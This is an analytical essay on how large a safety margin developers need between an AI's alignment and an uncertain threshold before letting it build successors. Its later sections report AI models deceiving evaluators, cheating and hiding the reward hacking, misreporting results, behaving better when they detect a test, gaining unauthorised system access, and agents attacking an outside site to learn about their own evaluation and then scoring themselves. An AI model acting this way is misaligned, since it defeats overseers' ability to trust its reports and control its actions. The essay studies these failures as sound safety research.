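Let *A* be the true alignment of the first AI that builds successors, and *T* the alignment threshold. The process fails if *A* is below *T*. Developers know neither number exactly, but they have a test score that should be close to *A* and a best guess at *T*, so they can treat *A* and *T* as random quantities. Each has a mean, the best estimate, and a standard deviation, roughly the typical size of the error. A *prior* is the distribution someone holds before any test.

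Engineers face the same problem with a beam's strength and its load. *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, a 1980 report on building loads from the US National Bureau of Standards, sets out a method based on strength minus load. If the two are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), their difference is also normally distributed. Its mean is the mean strength minus the mean load, and its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is the sum of the two variances. The beam fails if the difference is negative, so the risk depends only on how many standard deviations the mean difference lies above zero.

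Now put *A* in place of strength and *T* in place of load. Let *s* be the standard deviation of *A*, *u* the standard deviation of *T*, and *m* the safety margin between the two best estimates. Then

P(failure) = P(*A* < *T*) = Φ(−*m* / √(*s*² + *u*²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Solving for the margin gives

*m* = *z* × √(*s*² + *u*²),

where *z* is the number of standard deviations that leaves only the accepted risk beyond it. Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026), a set of engineering course notes, lists 2.33 for a risk of 1% (2.326 before rounding), 3.09 for 0.1% and 4.75 for one in a million.

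In a made-up example, the test score has a standard deviation of 0.03 and the threshold has one of 0.04. The combined standard deviation is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. Keeping the risk of failure to 1% requires a margin of 0.116, and keeping it to 0.1% requires 0.155. If the best guess at the threshold is 0.60, developers should aim for a score of 0.716 or 0.755, respectively. Making failure ten times less likely adds only about 0.04 to the margin because the tails of a bell curve are thin.

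Now suppose the standard deviation of the threshold is 0.20, which is probably still optimistic for something nobody has observed. The combined standard deviation is then 0.202, and keeping the risk to 1% requires a margin of 0.47. Adding that margin to 0.60 gives 1.07, which is more than full alignment.

Better alignment tests would barely reduce the margin in this case. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety's guidance on *Reliability* calls for methods that can show how much each uncertain quantity matters, and here the threshold accounts for 98% of the variance. A perfect test would cut the margin from 0.470 to 0.465, compared with a cut from 0.116 to 0.093 in the earlier example.

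The figure of 1.07 makes sense if the probability above 1 can be read as the chance that no basin of attraction exists, for example because even a fully aligned AI would be too poor a researcher to make its successors better. A bell curve with mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.20 puts about 2.3% of its probability above 1, so on that reading no starting alignment brings the risk below 2.3%. Developers who are sure that a basin exists can cut the curve off at 0 and 1 and rescale what remains. They then need a true alignment of about 0.97 for a 1% risk, and they have to know it exactly.

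The 1% itself is arbitrary. The National Bureau of Standards based its acceptable risk on existing practice. Its engineers worked out how many standard deviations of safety existing design standards provided, found about 3.0 for ordinary loads and snow, 2.5 for wind and 1.75 for earthquakes, and chose new rules to match. They could do this because buildings designed to the old standards had mostly stayed up. Duke University's notes describe another method: add the cost of building to the cost of failure multiplied by its probability, and pick the design with the lowest total. Developers who tried this for alignment would have to put a price on an AI catastrophe, and people disagree enormously about that.

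### Errors that move together

The formula holds only if errors in *A* and *T* are independent. They would not be if the same flaw made a system less aligned than it looks and also raised the alignment it needs. In the worst case, the two standard deviations add, giving 0.07 in the first example and raising the margin for a 1% risk from 0.116 to 0.163.

Developers may also be too confident in the score. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can measure an advanced AI's alignment directly, because that would mean putting it where it could do serious harm and watching. Researchers have to rely on proxies, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internal workings, and then judge how well the results indicate alignment. Bowkis and colleagues think the errors in this evidence will be correlated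 because the studies share assumptions and methods, and when AI agents do the research, the agents also share weights and training data. A safety assessment that misjudges these correlations can be badly wrong even if every study in it is correct.

Suppose developers average ten tests, each with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the threshold has a standard deviation of 0.04 (these numbers are invented). If the test errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.032, and keeping the risk to 1% requires a margin of 0.119. If each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the average has a standard deviation of 0.074, and the required margin rises to 0.196. Developers who wrongly assumed independence and used a margin of 0.119 would therefore face a risk of about 8%, not 1%.

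### When developers don't know the shape of the distribution

The bell curve is an assumption. The National Bureau of Standards warned that engineers seldom know these distributions precisely and sometimes know only the mean and variance with any confidence. Two distributions with the same mean and variance can give very different chances of failure because their tails differ.

*Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (Roald, Oldewurtel and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem in electricity grids. Wind and solar output differ from the forecast, so operators have to leave some capacity free on each line. The paper calls this an uncertainty margin and calculates it under several assumptions about the forecast errors. When many separate sources feed into a line, a bell curve can be a good approximation even if no single source follows it,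 because a sum of many small, unrelated errors tends towards that shape. The alignment threshold, by contrast, seems to depend mostly on one or two large questions, such as whether the flaws that survive training are stable preferences or mistakes by the AI's own standards.

Developers who don't want to assume a bell curve can use Cantelli's inequality. For any distribution with a finite mean and standard deviation σ, the probability of landing at least λ above the mean is at most σ² / (σ² + λ²). Setting this bound to 1% gives λ = √99 × σ, or about 9.95 standard deviations. *(Stochastic) Model Predictive Control* (2021) uses the inequality in this form to calculate how far inside a limit an automatic controller must stay. With the combined deviation of 0.05, the margin is 0.497, so with a threshold of 0.60 developers would have to aim for 1.097, which is off the scale even in the better-understood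 case.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that no bound based on the mean and variance alone can be tighter than this inequality, even though it looks wasteful, because for some distribution the risk is as high as the bound allows. Suppose developers know *A* exactly, and the threshold has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The threshold could then have a 98.5% chance of being 0.594 and a 1.5% chance of being 1. A developer who knew only the mean and standard deviation could not rule this out, and nothing short of full alignment would bring the risk down to 1%.

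Knowing a little about the distribution's shape allows a smaller margin. For a risk ε of up to one in six, Roald and colleagues also give a multiplier of √(4/(9ε) − 1) for distributions with a single peak and √(2/(9ε)) for those that are also symmetric. The table applies these to the invented combined deviation of 0.05. With a best guess of 0.60, only 0.40 of the scale is left for a margin.

| What developers know about the shape | Standard deviations for 1% risk | Margin for 1% risk | Margin for 0.1% risk |
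|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 | 0.116 | 0.155 |
| Single peak, symmetric | 4.71 | 0.236 | 0.745 |
| Single peak | 6.59 | 0.330 | 1.053 |
| Nothing | 9.95 | 0.497 | 1.580 |

At a risk of 0.1%, only the bell curve gives a margin that fits, so a developer who claims a risk that low is relying almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

### A threshold that could be anywhere

Developers who feel they know only that the threshold *T* lies between 0 and 1 might express this with a uniform prior, which gives intervals of equal length equal probability. Whether ignorance justifies any prior is disputed. If the true starting alignment is *A*, the process fails when *T* lies between *A* and 1, so the risk is 1 − *A*. A starting alignment of 0.90 leaves a 10% risk, and a 1% risk requires 0.99. A well-known model of a race between AI developers uses the same rule.

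Under this prior, random error in the alignment test does not change the risk on average. The risk falls linearly as alignment improves, so the chance that a system is 0.02 better than its score cancels out the equal chance that it is 0.02 worse. But a test that scores systems too high on average raises the risk by the full amount of its bias.

Evidence about the threshold helps only if it rules out values at the top of the range. Suppose researchers proved that the threshold was at most 0.80, and the prior was uniform below that. A starting alignment of 0.792 would then give a 1% risk. If they proved instead that the threshold was at least 0.50, they would also have narrowed the range, but developers would need a starting alignment of 0.995 for the same risk. That is more than they needed before the proof, because all the probability would now lie in the upper half of the scale.

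### Why the tail sets the margin

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the threshold is either 0.50, because the basin is wide, or 0.95, because it is narrow. If the chance of a narrow basin is 0.9%, a starting alignment of 0.50 keeps the risk below 1%. If the chance is 1.1%, developers need 0.95 to stay below 1%. That small increase in the chance of a narrow basin raises the average threshold by less than 0.001 but the required starting alignment by 0.45.

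The usual formula assumes the threshold follows a bell curve, so it can set the target too low when the threshold has two widely separated possible values. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 if the basin is narrow, which has a 10% chance, and 0.50 otherwise. The threshold then has a mean of 0.545 and a standard deviation of 0.135, and the formula gives a target of 0.86 for a 1% risk. The true risk at 0.86 is 10%, the same as at 0.50, so the extra work to get from 0.50 to 0.86 would not reduce the risk.

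A developer weighing the dispute over the basin might think Gillen's pessimism about corrigibility is probably wrong and still give it a 5% chance of being right. That developer puts 5% of the probability at or near the top of the scale, or beyond it, so a 1% target requires an AI that would be safe even if Gillen were right. Optimistic arguments lower the average threshold, but they reduce the required margin only if they push the pessimistic view below 1%. Very few people could honestly claim that much confidence about an argument this unsettled.

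*The Probability Conflation* (2023), a contribution to a dispute about forecasting tournaments, gives the mathematics behind this sensitivity. Setting a margin requires starting with a small probability and finding the corresponding level. In the tail, small errors in the probability cause much larger errors in the level. On an alignment scale the error is bounded, but it can easily be as large as the gap between an ordinary system and a perfect one.

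### What experts' guesses are worth

Developers' obvious source for the tail of the prior is the judgement of people who have thought about the problem. There are good reasons not to rely heavily on their judgement. One is that scientists estimate their own errors poorly, even for quantities they can measure.

In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and studies in which several laboratories measured the same thing. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by its reported uncertainty. If the errors followed a bell curve, fewer than one pair in a million should differ by more than five standard deviations. The actual share was 2% in medicine, 2.4% in particle physics and 12% in the comparisons between laboratories. Nobody would have listed some of the causes in advance. For years, physicists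 at a large collider in Geneva didn't realise that current leaking from nearby railway lines was disturbing their magnets.

If errors about alignment followed the pattern in medicine, a 1% risk would need a margin of about five reported standard deviations, because 2% of pairs differ by more than that, half of them in each direction. If they followed the pattern in the laboratory comparisons, even ten wouldn't be enough, because 4.2% of pairs differed by more than ten. Cantelli's inequality limits the risk to at most 1% at 9.95 standard deviations, whatever the shape of the distribution, but only if the standard deviation is the true one. The laboratories had reported standard deviations that were too small, and the inequality wouldn't protect developers who made the same mistake.

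The argument behind an estimate can also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when an expert calculates a tiny probability, the result is conditional on the argument being sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers calculate a risk of 0.1%, that there is a 5% chance their reasoning contains a serious flaw, and that the risk is 20% if it does. The total risk is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Doubling the margin might bring the calculated 0.1% close to zero, but the total would still be about 1% unless the larger margin also protected against the flaw.

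Forecasting records give little help in deciding whether optimists or pessimists about long-run risks deserve more weight. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, both specialists and forecasters with strong track records, about a range of risks to humanity. By the time it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, an outcome the strong forecasters had given only a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. One such miss could be bad luck, but across four questions on AI benchmarks the strong forecasters had given the actual results an average chance of only 9.7%. Accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with how large people thought the long-run risks were.

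People could at least check the answers to those questions within a few years. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, separates topics where some experts know enough to make informed predictions from topics where none do. The alignment threshold seems to be the second kind. Experts can still describe how the basin might be narrow, which is useful because it stops developers from leaving those cases out. It is much harder to justify putting the chance of a narrow basin at 0.5% rather than 5%, and the margin depends on that difference.

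### One threshold or a new one in each generation

So far we have treated the threshold as a single number that the first system either clears or doesn't. If that is right, developers take the risk once, because the successors of a system that starts above the threshold move further above it. A 1% risk at the start is therefore still 1% after 20 generations.

Each generation might instead have its own threshold, because a more capable successor meets new situations and can do harm in new ways. If each generation carries an independent 1% risk of failure, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The total risk is therefore about 18%, and it rises to 63% over 100 generations. To keep the total at 1% over 20 generations, developers would have to keep the risk per generation to about 0.05%. If the threshold follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, this only raises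 the required margin from 0.116 to 0.164. With a uniform prior, every generation would need an alignment of 0.9995.

The total risk could easily fall between 1% and 18%, because failures bunch together if neighbouring generations have similar thresholds or if developers repeat the same mistake each time. Shared errors did harm among the three AI reviewers, but in a chain of generations a single failure is enough to do the damage, so it is better for the failures to coincide.

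Plans for automated alignment research look more like the repeated case. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI agents helps produce the evidence that the next is safe, so every handover is another chance to be wrong. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, makes a similar point about AI that revises its own method of improvement. If the revised method selects future successors, people must recheck any guarantee they established for the old one. The survey treats it as an open question whether such requirements hold over long sequences of updates.

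The hope behind the basin of attraction is that the margin grows faster than the risks accumulate. If the margin doubles in the second generation, from 2.33 to 4.65 standard deviations, a new threshold adds a risk of less than two in a million. Later generations add even less if the margin keeps growing, so the total risk stays at about 1%. Twenty generations are dangerous mainly if the margin stays the same or shrinks.

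*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of AI systems that vary in how aligned they are and reproduce after human control has ended. Where alignment is a burden and brings no reproductive advantage, the more aligned types lose ground on average to fully self-directed ones, and they lose it faster the more AI generations there are in each human generation. In the model, people can counter this by continuing to offer benefits that favour aligned systems. Without those benefits or something similar, there is no basin of attraction to restore lost alignment, and a safety margin only delays failure. If each generation lost 0.01 of alignment, a margin of 0.116 would be gone after 12 generations, which is one year for an AI that builds a successor every month.

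## Can developers aim far above any plausible threshold?

Developers who can't find the alignment threshold could try to make its exact position irrelevant. They would align the first successor-building AI as well as they can, and count on it being well above the threshold, wherever that is.

Aiming far above any plausible threshold still requires an estimate of which thresholds are plausible. A developer who stops at 0.90 because a threshold above 0.80 seems far-fetched has given the top fifth of the scale almost no probability, which Gillen would dispute. A developer who thinks every value is plausible has no reason to stop short of 1, but nobody knows how to build a perfectly aligned system. In practice, where developers stop depends on how likely they think a higher threshold is and how bad they think it would be to fall short of it.

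### When to stop

Let *a* be starting alignment, *C*(*a*) the cost of reaching it (including delay), and *L* the loss if the process fails. Let *F*(*a*) be the probability that the threshold is at or below *a*, and *f*(*a*) the density of the prior at *a*, meaning how thickly the prior spreads probability around that point. Developers want to minimise

*L* × (1 − *F*(*a*)) + *C*(*a*).

If they raise alignment by a small step *h*, the chance of failure falls by about *f*(*a*) × *h*, which saves *L* × *f*(*a*) × *h* on average. The step costs about *C*′(*a*) × *h*, where *C*′ is the marginal cost, the rate at which the cost rises with alignment. The step is worth taking as long as it saves more than it costs, so developers should stop where

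*L* × *f*(*a*) = *C*′(*a*).

With a uniform prior, *f*(*a*) is 1 everywhere. Suppose, for illustration, that reaching *a* costs 1/(1 − *a*), so halving the remaining shortfall doubles the cost. The marginal cost is then 1/(1 − *a*)², and the rule gives *a* = 1 − 1/√*L*. The target is 0.90 for a loss of 100 and 0.99 for a loss of 10,000.

A catastrophe a hundred times worse therefore justifies cutting its probability only tenfold, from 10% to 1%, so the expected loss from failure rises from 10 to 100. Anyone who finds a 1% risk unacceptable must put the loss above 10,000 or think alignment is easier than assumed here. But the answer isn't very sensitive to *L*. If two developers' estimates of the loss differ by a factor of four, the shortfalls they allow differ by only a factor of two.

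The prior over the threshold matters more. If the threshold follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the same costs give targets of about 0.74 for a loss of 100 and 0.80 for a loss of 10,000. For the larger loss, developers would spend 5 on alignment, compared with 100 under the uniform prior, and would also face a much smaller risk, so aiming high is an expensive substitute for rough knowledge of the threshold.

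The rule can also make developers stop too early. Suppose again that the threshold is either 0.50 or 0.95. The density between those values is zero, so just above 0.50 another small step does not reduce the risk, and a developer following the rule would stop. But going all the way to 0.95 raises the cost by 18 (from 2 to 20) and removes all the remaining risk. That is worth doing if the chance of a narrow basin is above 18% when the loss is 100, or above 0.18% when the loss is 10,000. Developers who suspect that the threshold has several widely separated possible values should compare total costs across the whole scale.

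AI companies already make a small version of this trade-off. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's pre-release tests, Anthropic says it chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get past a model's safeguards. Those safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. With a wider margin, they also block more harmless ones. Anthropic can count the harmless requests it blocks, so it has some idea of the margin's drawbacks. For starting alignment, nobody has measured how the drawbacks grow as developers aim higher, or how likely each possible threshold is.

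### What current methods can fix

The rule assumes that developers can reach 0.90 or 0.99 if they spend enough. Some of the best evidence that they might comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which Claude agents tried to fix ten known alignment failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, checked the results against several safety benchmarks at once, and tried again, while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

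The agents found fixes for all ten. A model can learn to pass one benchmark without improving in any other way, so the researchers also tested the best methods on benchmarks they had withheld and on Petri, an open-source tool that simulates adversarial multi-turn conversations. The improvements carried over to both, and to models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had worked on.

Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. From a hypothetical starting score of 0.60, the agents would have raised the model to 0.94 and the humans would have raised it to 0.68. Reaching 0.99 would require closing 97.5% of the gap.

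This result supports the idea of a basin of attraction, because an imperfect AI repaired flaws in other models. But people had chosen the ten failures, and every one of them already had a benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when alignment work is harder to score, optimisation leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. AI agents may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, or propose solutions that rest on arguments people can't evaluate. If the decisive flaw is a stable preference for slightly the wrong thing, the agents have no benchmark to improve on.

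### Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Astra

Results from the most capable models are more mixed. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original news report did not identify, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

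GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved by becoming less prone to "model laziness", in which an AI stops before it has finished the task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Agents that give up too early and agents that push past their limits to finish both fail to do what their developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to find the right balance between the two. Developers who try to maximize alignment may therefore gain on one measure and lose on another, and whether the overall level has risen depends on how they weigh the two.

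OpenAI still has to investigate what caused the regression. Until it knows, it has little basis for predicting whether the next version will be better or worse. The episode does show that a company will give up a release when a model falls short of its standard. But Jain described that standard as particularly high for models that go to users, and a model can build its successors without leaving the company.

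Anthropic released Opus 5.5 the same month. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, the model helped with legitimate security tasks at the highest rate of any model compared, but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. In longer conversations, it handled questions about biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. However, Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* quotes Anthropic as saying the model is "much less likely than recent models" to overstep its boundaries or take actions that are hard to reverse.

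Refusing malicious requests matters mostly for misuse by people, so Opus 5.5's poor result there is fairly weak evidence of how it would behave if it were building a successor. Staying within boundaries is more relevant, and the model improved at that. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, but that is a judgement about what the model might do, which depends partly on its capabilities. The rating therefore doesn't measure the model's starting alignment.

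### When a penalty teaches concealment

Much of the deception in recent models seems to start with reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. The obvious remedy, having a monitor look for cheating and penalising it, may not work. Paul Christiano, whose essay on corrigibility introduced the basin, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to a summary of his argument in the text he and Wiblin published, models "sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly rather than stop" when developers penalise them, and developers can't yet count on any of the available fixes. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke for himself, thinks developers should probably slow down now.

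El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports an OpenAI board member's account of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code. By his account, the agents had found that cheating was the fastest way to finish their test and realised that they would be penalised if the evaluators found out. They then attacked Hugging Face to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them. In less than a week they had taken over parts of OpenAI's internal system and were giving themselves high scores. The incident shows that models can anticipate a penalty and act to avoid it, but not that penalties in training made them more secretive, because there was no comparison with similar models that had never been penalised.

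*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models trained against an AI judge learned to cheat too subtly for the judge to notice, or to impersonate it. A monitor that is useful early in training may therefore fail to detect cheating later.

In the simple mathematical model in *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026), a penalty for cheating can restore honest work on tasks that the AI is confident it can solve. On other tasks, the penalty replaces open cheating with hidden cheating if hiding lowers the AI's payoff by less than the penalty it avoids and hidden cheating still has a higher payoff than honest work.

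Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passing answer earns a reward of 1, detected cheating is penalized by 1, and hiding a cheat reduces the reward by 0.1 but avoids detection half the time. Hidden cheating then earns 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average. An AI with a 90% chance of solving the task earns more by working honestly, but one with a 30% chance earns more by cheating and hiding it. If the task is impossible, honest work earns nothing, so the monitor would have to catch 90% of hidden cheating to remove the incentive to cheat.

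Hochberg finds that developers can avoid some of this by rewarding an AI for honestly reporting that it can't solve a task. In the example, a reward of 0.5 for such a report would make honesty the better choice, even with a monitor that misses half the hidden cheating. But developers would have to be able to tell which tasks are impossible, or the AI could collect 0.5 for giving up on solvable ones.

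Researchers are working on other ways around the problem. Hu and colleagues let a model learn from the cheating that a monitor detects, but confine that learning to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This also prevented cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, though so far only with small models and simple monitors. The AI company Goodfire uses signals from inside a model to reward it for reaching an answer in the right way. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the company has tested this only on models about 1/300th the size of the most capable ones.

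In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from the week after the lectures, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control an AI far more capable than they are. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution while they are rapidly improving themselves. A developer who plans to start far above the threshold wants most of the problem solved before that stage.

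### Has alignment improved with each model?

Optimists can reply that each model is better aligned than the last, so the first system to build successors will be much better aligned than today's models. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, with a few minor regressions. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic calling that model its best-aligned to date "by a significant margin". Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), though he remains very worried about future ones.

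Not every model has improved, though. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 misbehaved at about the same low rate as Opus 4.5, with some increases. In its tests, the later Claude Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in the areas that led OpenAI to shelve it. Models may well be improving overall, but any particular one could be worse than its predecessor. The model that matters is the one developers use to build successors.

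A rising alignment score may not mean a growing safety margin. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes this as the general pattern, with alignment techniques improving but capabilities improving faster.

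Uncertainty can also grow while scores improve. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to increased uncertainty after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model scores 0.02 higher than the last, but the standard deviation of the score rises from 0.03 to 0.06. If the threshold has a standard deviation of 0.04, the margin needed to keep the risk of falling below it at 1% rises from 0.116 to 0.168. That increase is larger than the gain in score, so the new model is further from being safe enough to use.

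The optimists' case also depends on how fast models improve. Suppose that current models are at 0.80 and that each new one halves the gap to 1. The next five models would reach 0.90, 0.95, 0.975, 0.988 and 0.994, so a developer who needs 0.99 would have to wait for the fifth. Even on this generous assumption, the trend supports waiting to use AI to build successors, but companies are handing over more of the work with each model.

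### Margins too small to measure

Even if a model clears the threshold, nobody can show that it does when the margin is smaller than the error in the alignment test. Suppose developers knew that the threshold was exactly 0.90, and their model scored 0.92 on a test with a standard deviation of 0.03. If they had no other information, there would be about a 25% chance that the model was below the threshold. To be 95% confident that it was above, they would need a score of about 0.95. If the threshold were above about 0.95, even a perfect score wouldn't give them that confidence. Tests are therefore least able to confirm success near the top of the scale, which is where developers would be aiming.

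Developers can reduce random errors like these by running more tests. About 300 independent runs without a failure are enough to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, provided the runs resemble the work the model will actually do. But a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will score too high however many tests developers run.

There is some evidence that this has begun to happen. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with an obvious opportunity to do so. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7%, whereas for the older Fable 5.1 the same line lowered it only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a developer who scored this one behaviour from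 0 to 1 could report either 0.66 or 0.93 for the same model, depending on whether the line was included. If the same 0.27 gap separated a measured 0.99 from the true level, the risk under a uniform prior would be 28%, compared with the 1% the developer expected.

Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. At first peralice thought the automated grader had wrongly flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. A developer who trusted its account would have corrected the test in the wrong direction.

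Developers also can't simply subtract a fixed amount from the scores of models that know they are being tested, because that knowledge can make a model behave better or worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude, "Hacker Opus", on the worst training tasks it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. Hacker Opus did no worse than regular Opus on ordinary alignment tests. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example, but would do such things if the prompt told it that it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. Fable 5.2, by contrast, behaved better when it learned that it was in a benchmark. An AI that builds successors would spend much of its time on graded work, since AI research relies heavily on benchmark scores.

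Developers can also miss incidents because their search leaves out relevant data. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR and found a fourth incident in them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents but no others of similar or worse severity.

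The wider search is reassuring about incidents of that kind, but Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage had flagged. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for people to follow, so they will have to rely more on AI to measure and review other AI systems. If the reviewing model has the same blind spots as the model it reviews, developers will overestimate their safety margin.

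## Can a margin be set with no estimate of the threshold?

To calculate a safety margin, developers subtract the alignment they need from the alignment they have achieved. If they have no estimate of how much alignment they need, they can't calculate the margin, however well they measure their system.

Developers could pick a level and stop there without calculating a margin, but their choice would still imply a view about the threshold. Suppose, using the same invented figures as before, that failure would mean a loss of 10,000 and developers stop at 0.90. Under the stopping rule for aiming high, this makes sense only if they think thresholds just above 0.90 are at least a hundred times less likely than a uniform prior would make them.

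Decision theorists have nevertheless proposed rules for people who can't assign probabilities at all, a situation they call decision under ignorance.

### What developers can decide without an estimate

Suppose two systems cost the same and take equally long to build, but one has a starting alignment of 0.90 and the other 0.70. Both succeed if the threshold is below 0.70, and both fail if it is above 0.90. If it lies in between, only the more aligned system succeeds. That system is never worse and sometimes better, so developers should choose it whatever they think the threshold is. Decision theorists say that it dominates the other. According to the economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, they agree that nobody should choose a dominated option.

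Dominance doesn't identify the better choice once extra alignment costs money. Developers who pay to reach 0.90 waste their money if the threshold is 0.50 and avoid a catastrophe if it is 0.80. Neither paying nor declining to pay is better in every case, so developers need some way to weight the cases.

### Maximin, minimax regret and equal weights

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.50, 0.80 or 0.99, and developers have a system at 0.70. They can let it start building successors now, raise its alignment to 0.90 first, or halt. They lose 100 if the process fails and 10 by raising the alignment. If they halt, they lose 70 wherever the threshold is.

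| Choice | Loss if threshold is 0.50 | Loss if 0.80 | Loss if 0.99 | Worst loss | Largest regret | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed at 0.70 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 66.7 |
| Raise to 0.90 | 10 | 10 | 110 | 110 | 40 | 43.3 |
| Halt | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The *maximin* rule, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A developer who follows this rule would halt, because the most they can lose by halting is 70.

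*Minimax regret* comes from another statistician, Leonard Savage. An option's regret in a given case is how much more it loses than the best option for that case. If the threshold is 0.80, the best choice is to raise alignment, which loses 10, so proceeding at 0.70 has a regret of 90. If the threshold is 0.99, the best choice is to halt, and raising alignment has a regret of 40. Developers who follow this rule choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is raising alignment.

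*Equal weighting* treats every case as equally likely and compares the average losses. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed it in 1774. Developers who follow it also raise alignment.

### How the list of thresholds decides the answer

Without the 0.99 case, the worst losses become 100 for proceeding, 10 for raising alignment and 70 for halting, so a developer who follows maximin now raises alignment. If only the 0.50 case remains, all three rules favour proceeding.

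The list of possible thresholds therefore serves as an estimate. Under maximin, a developer who includes 0.99 because Gillen might be right halts, while one who leaves it off as far-fetched spends 10 and goes ahead. Both have the same system and expect the same losses, but they disagree about whether a narrow basin is likely enough to include. Settling that would take the same evidence and guesswork that go into a prior.

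Manski acknowledges that the list is subjective, though he thinks people should base it on plausible theory and available data. He also notes that decision theory assumes the list is complete, so it does not address possibilities nobody has thought of. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb would have been no safer applying any of these rules to their range of possible yields, because the range didn't include 15 megatons.

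Maximin has another odd consequence if halting isn't an option. With 0.99 back on the list, proceeding at 0.70 loses at most 100 and raising alignment loses at most 110. Developers who follow maximin would therefore spend nothing on extra alignment, because they would be planning for a case in which it doesn't help.

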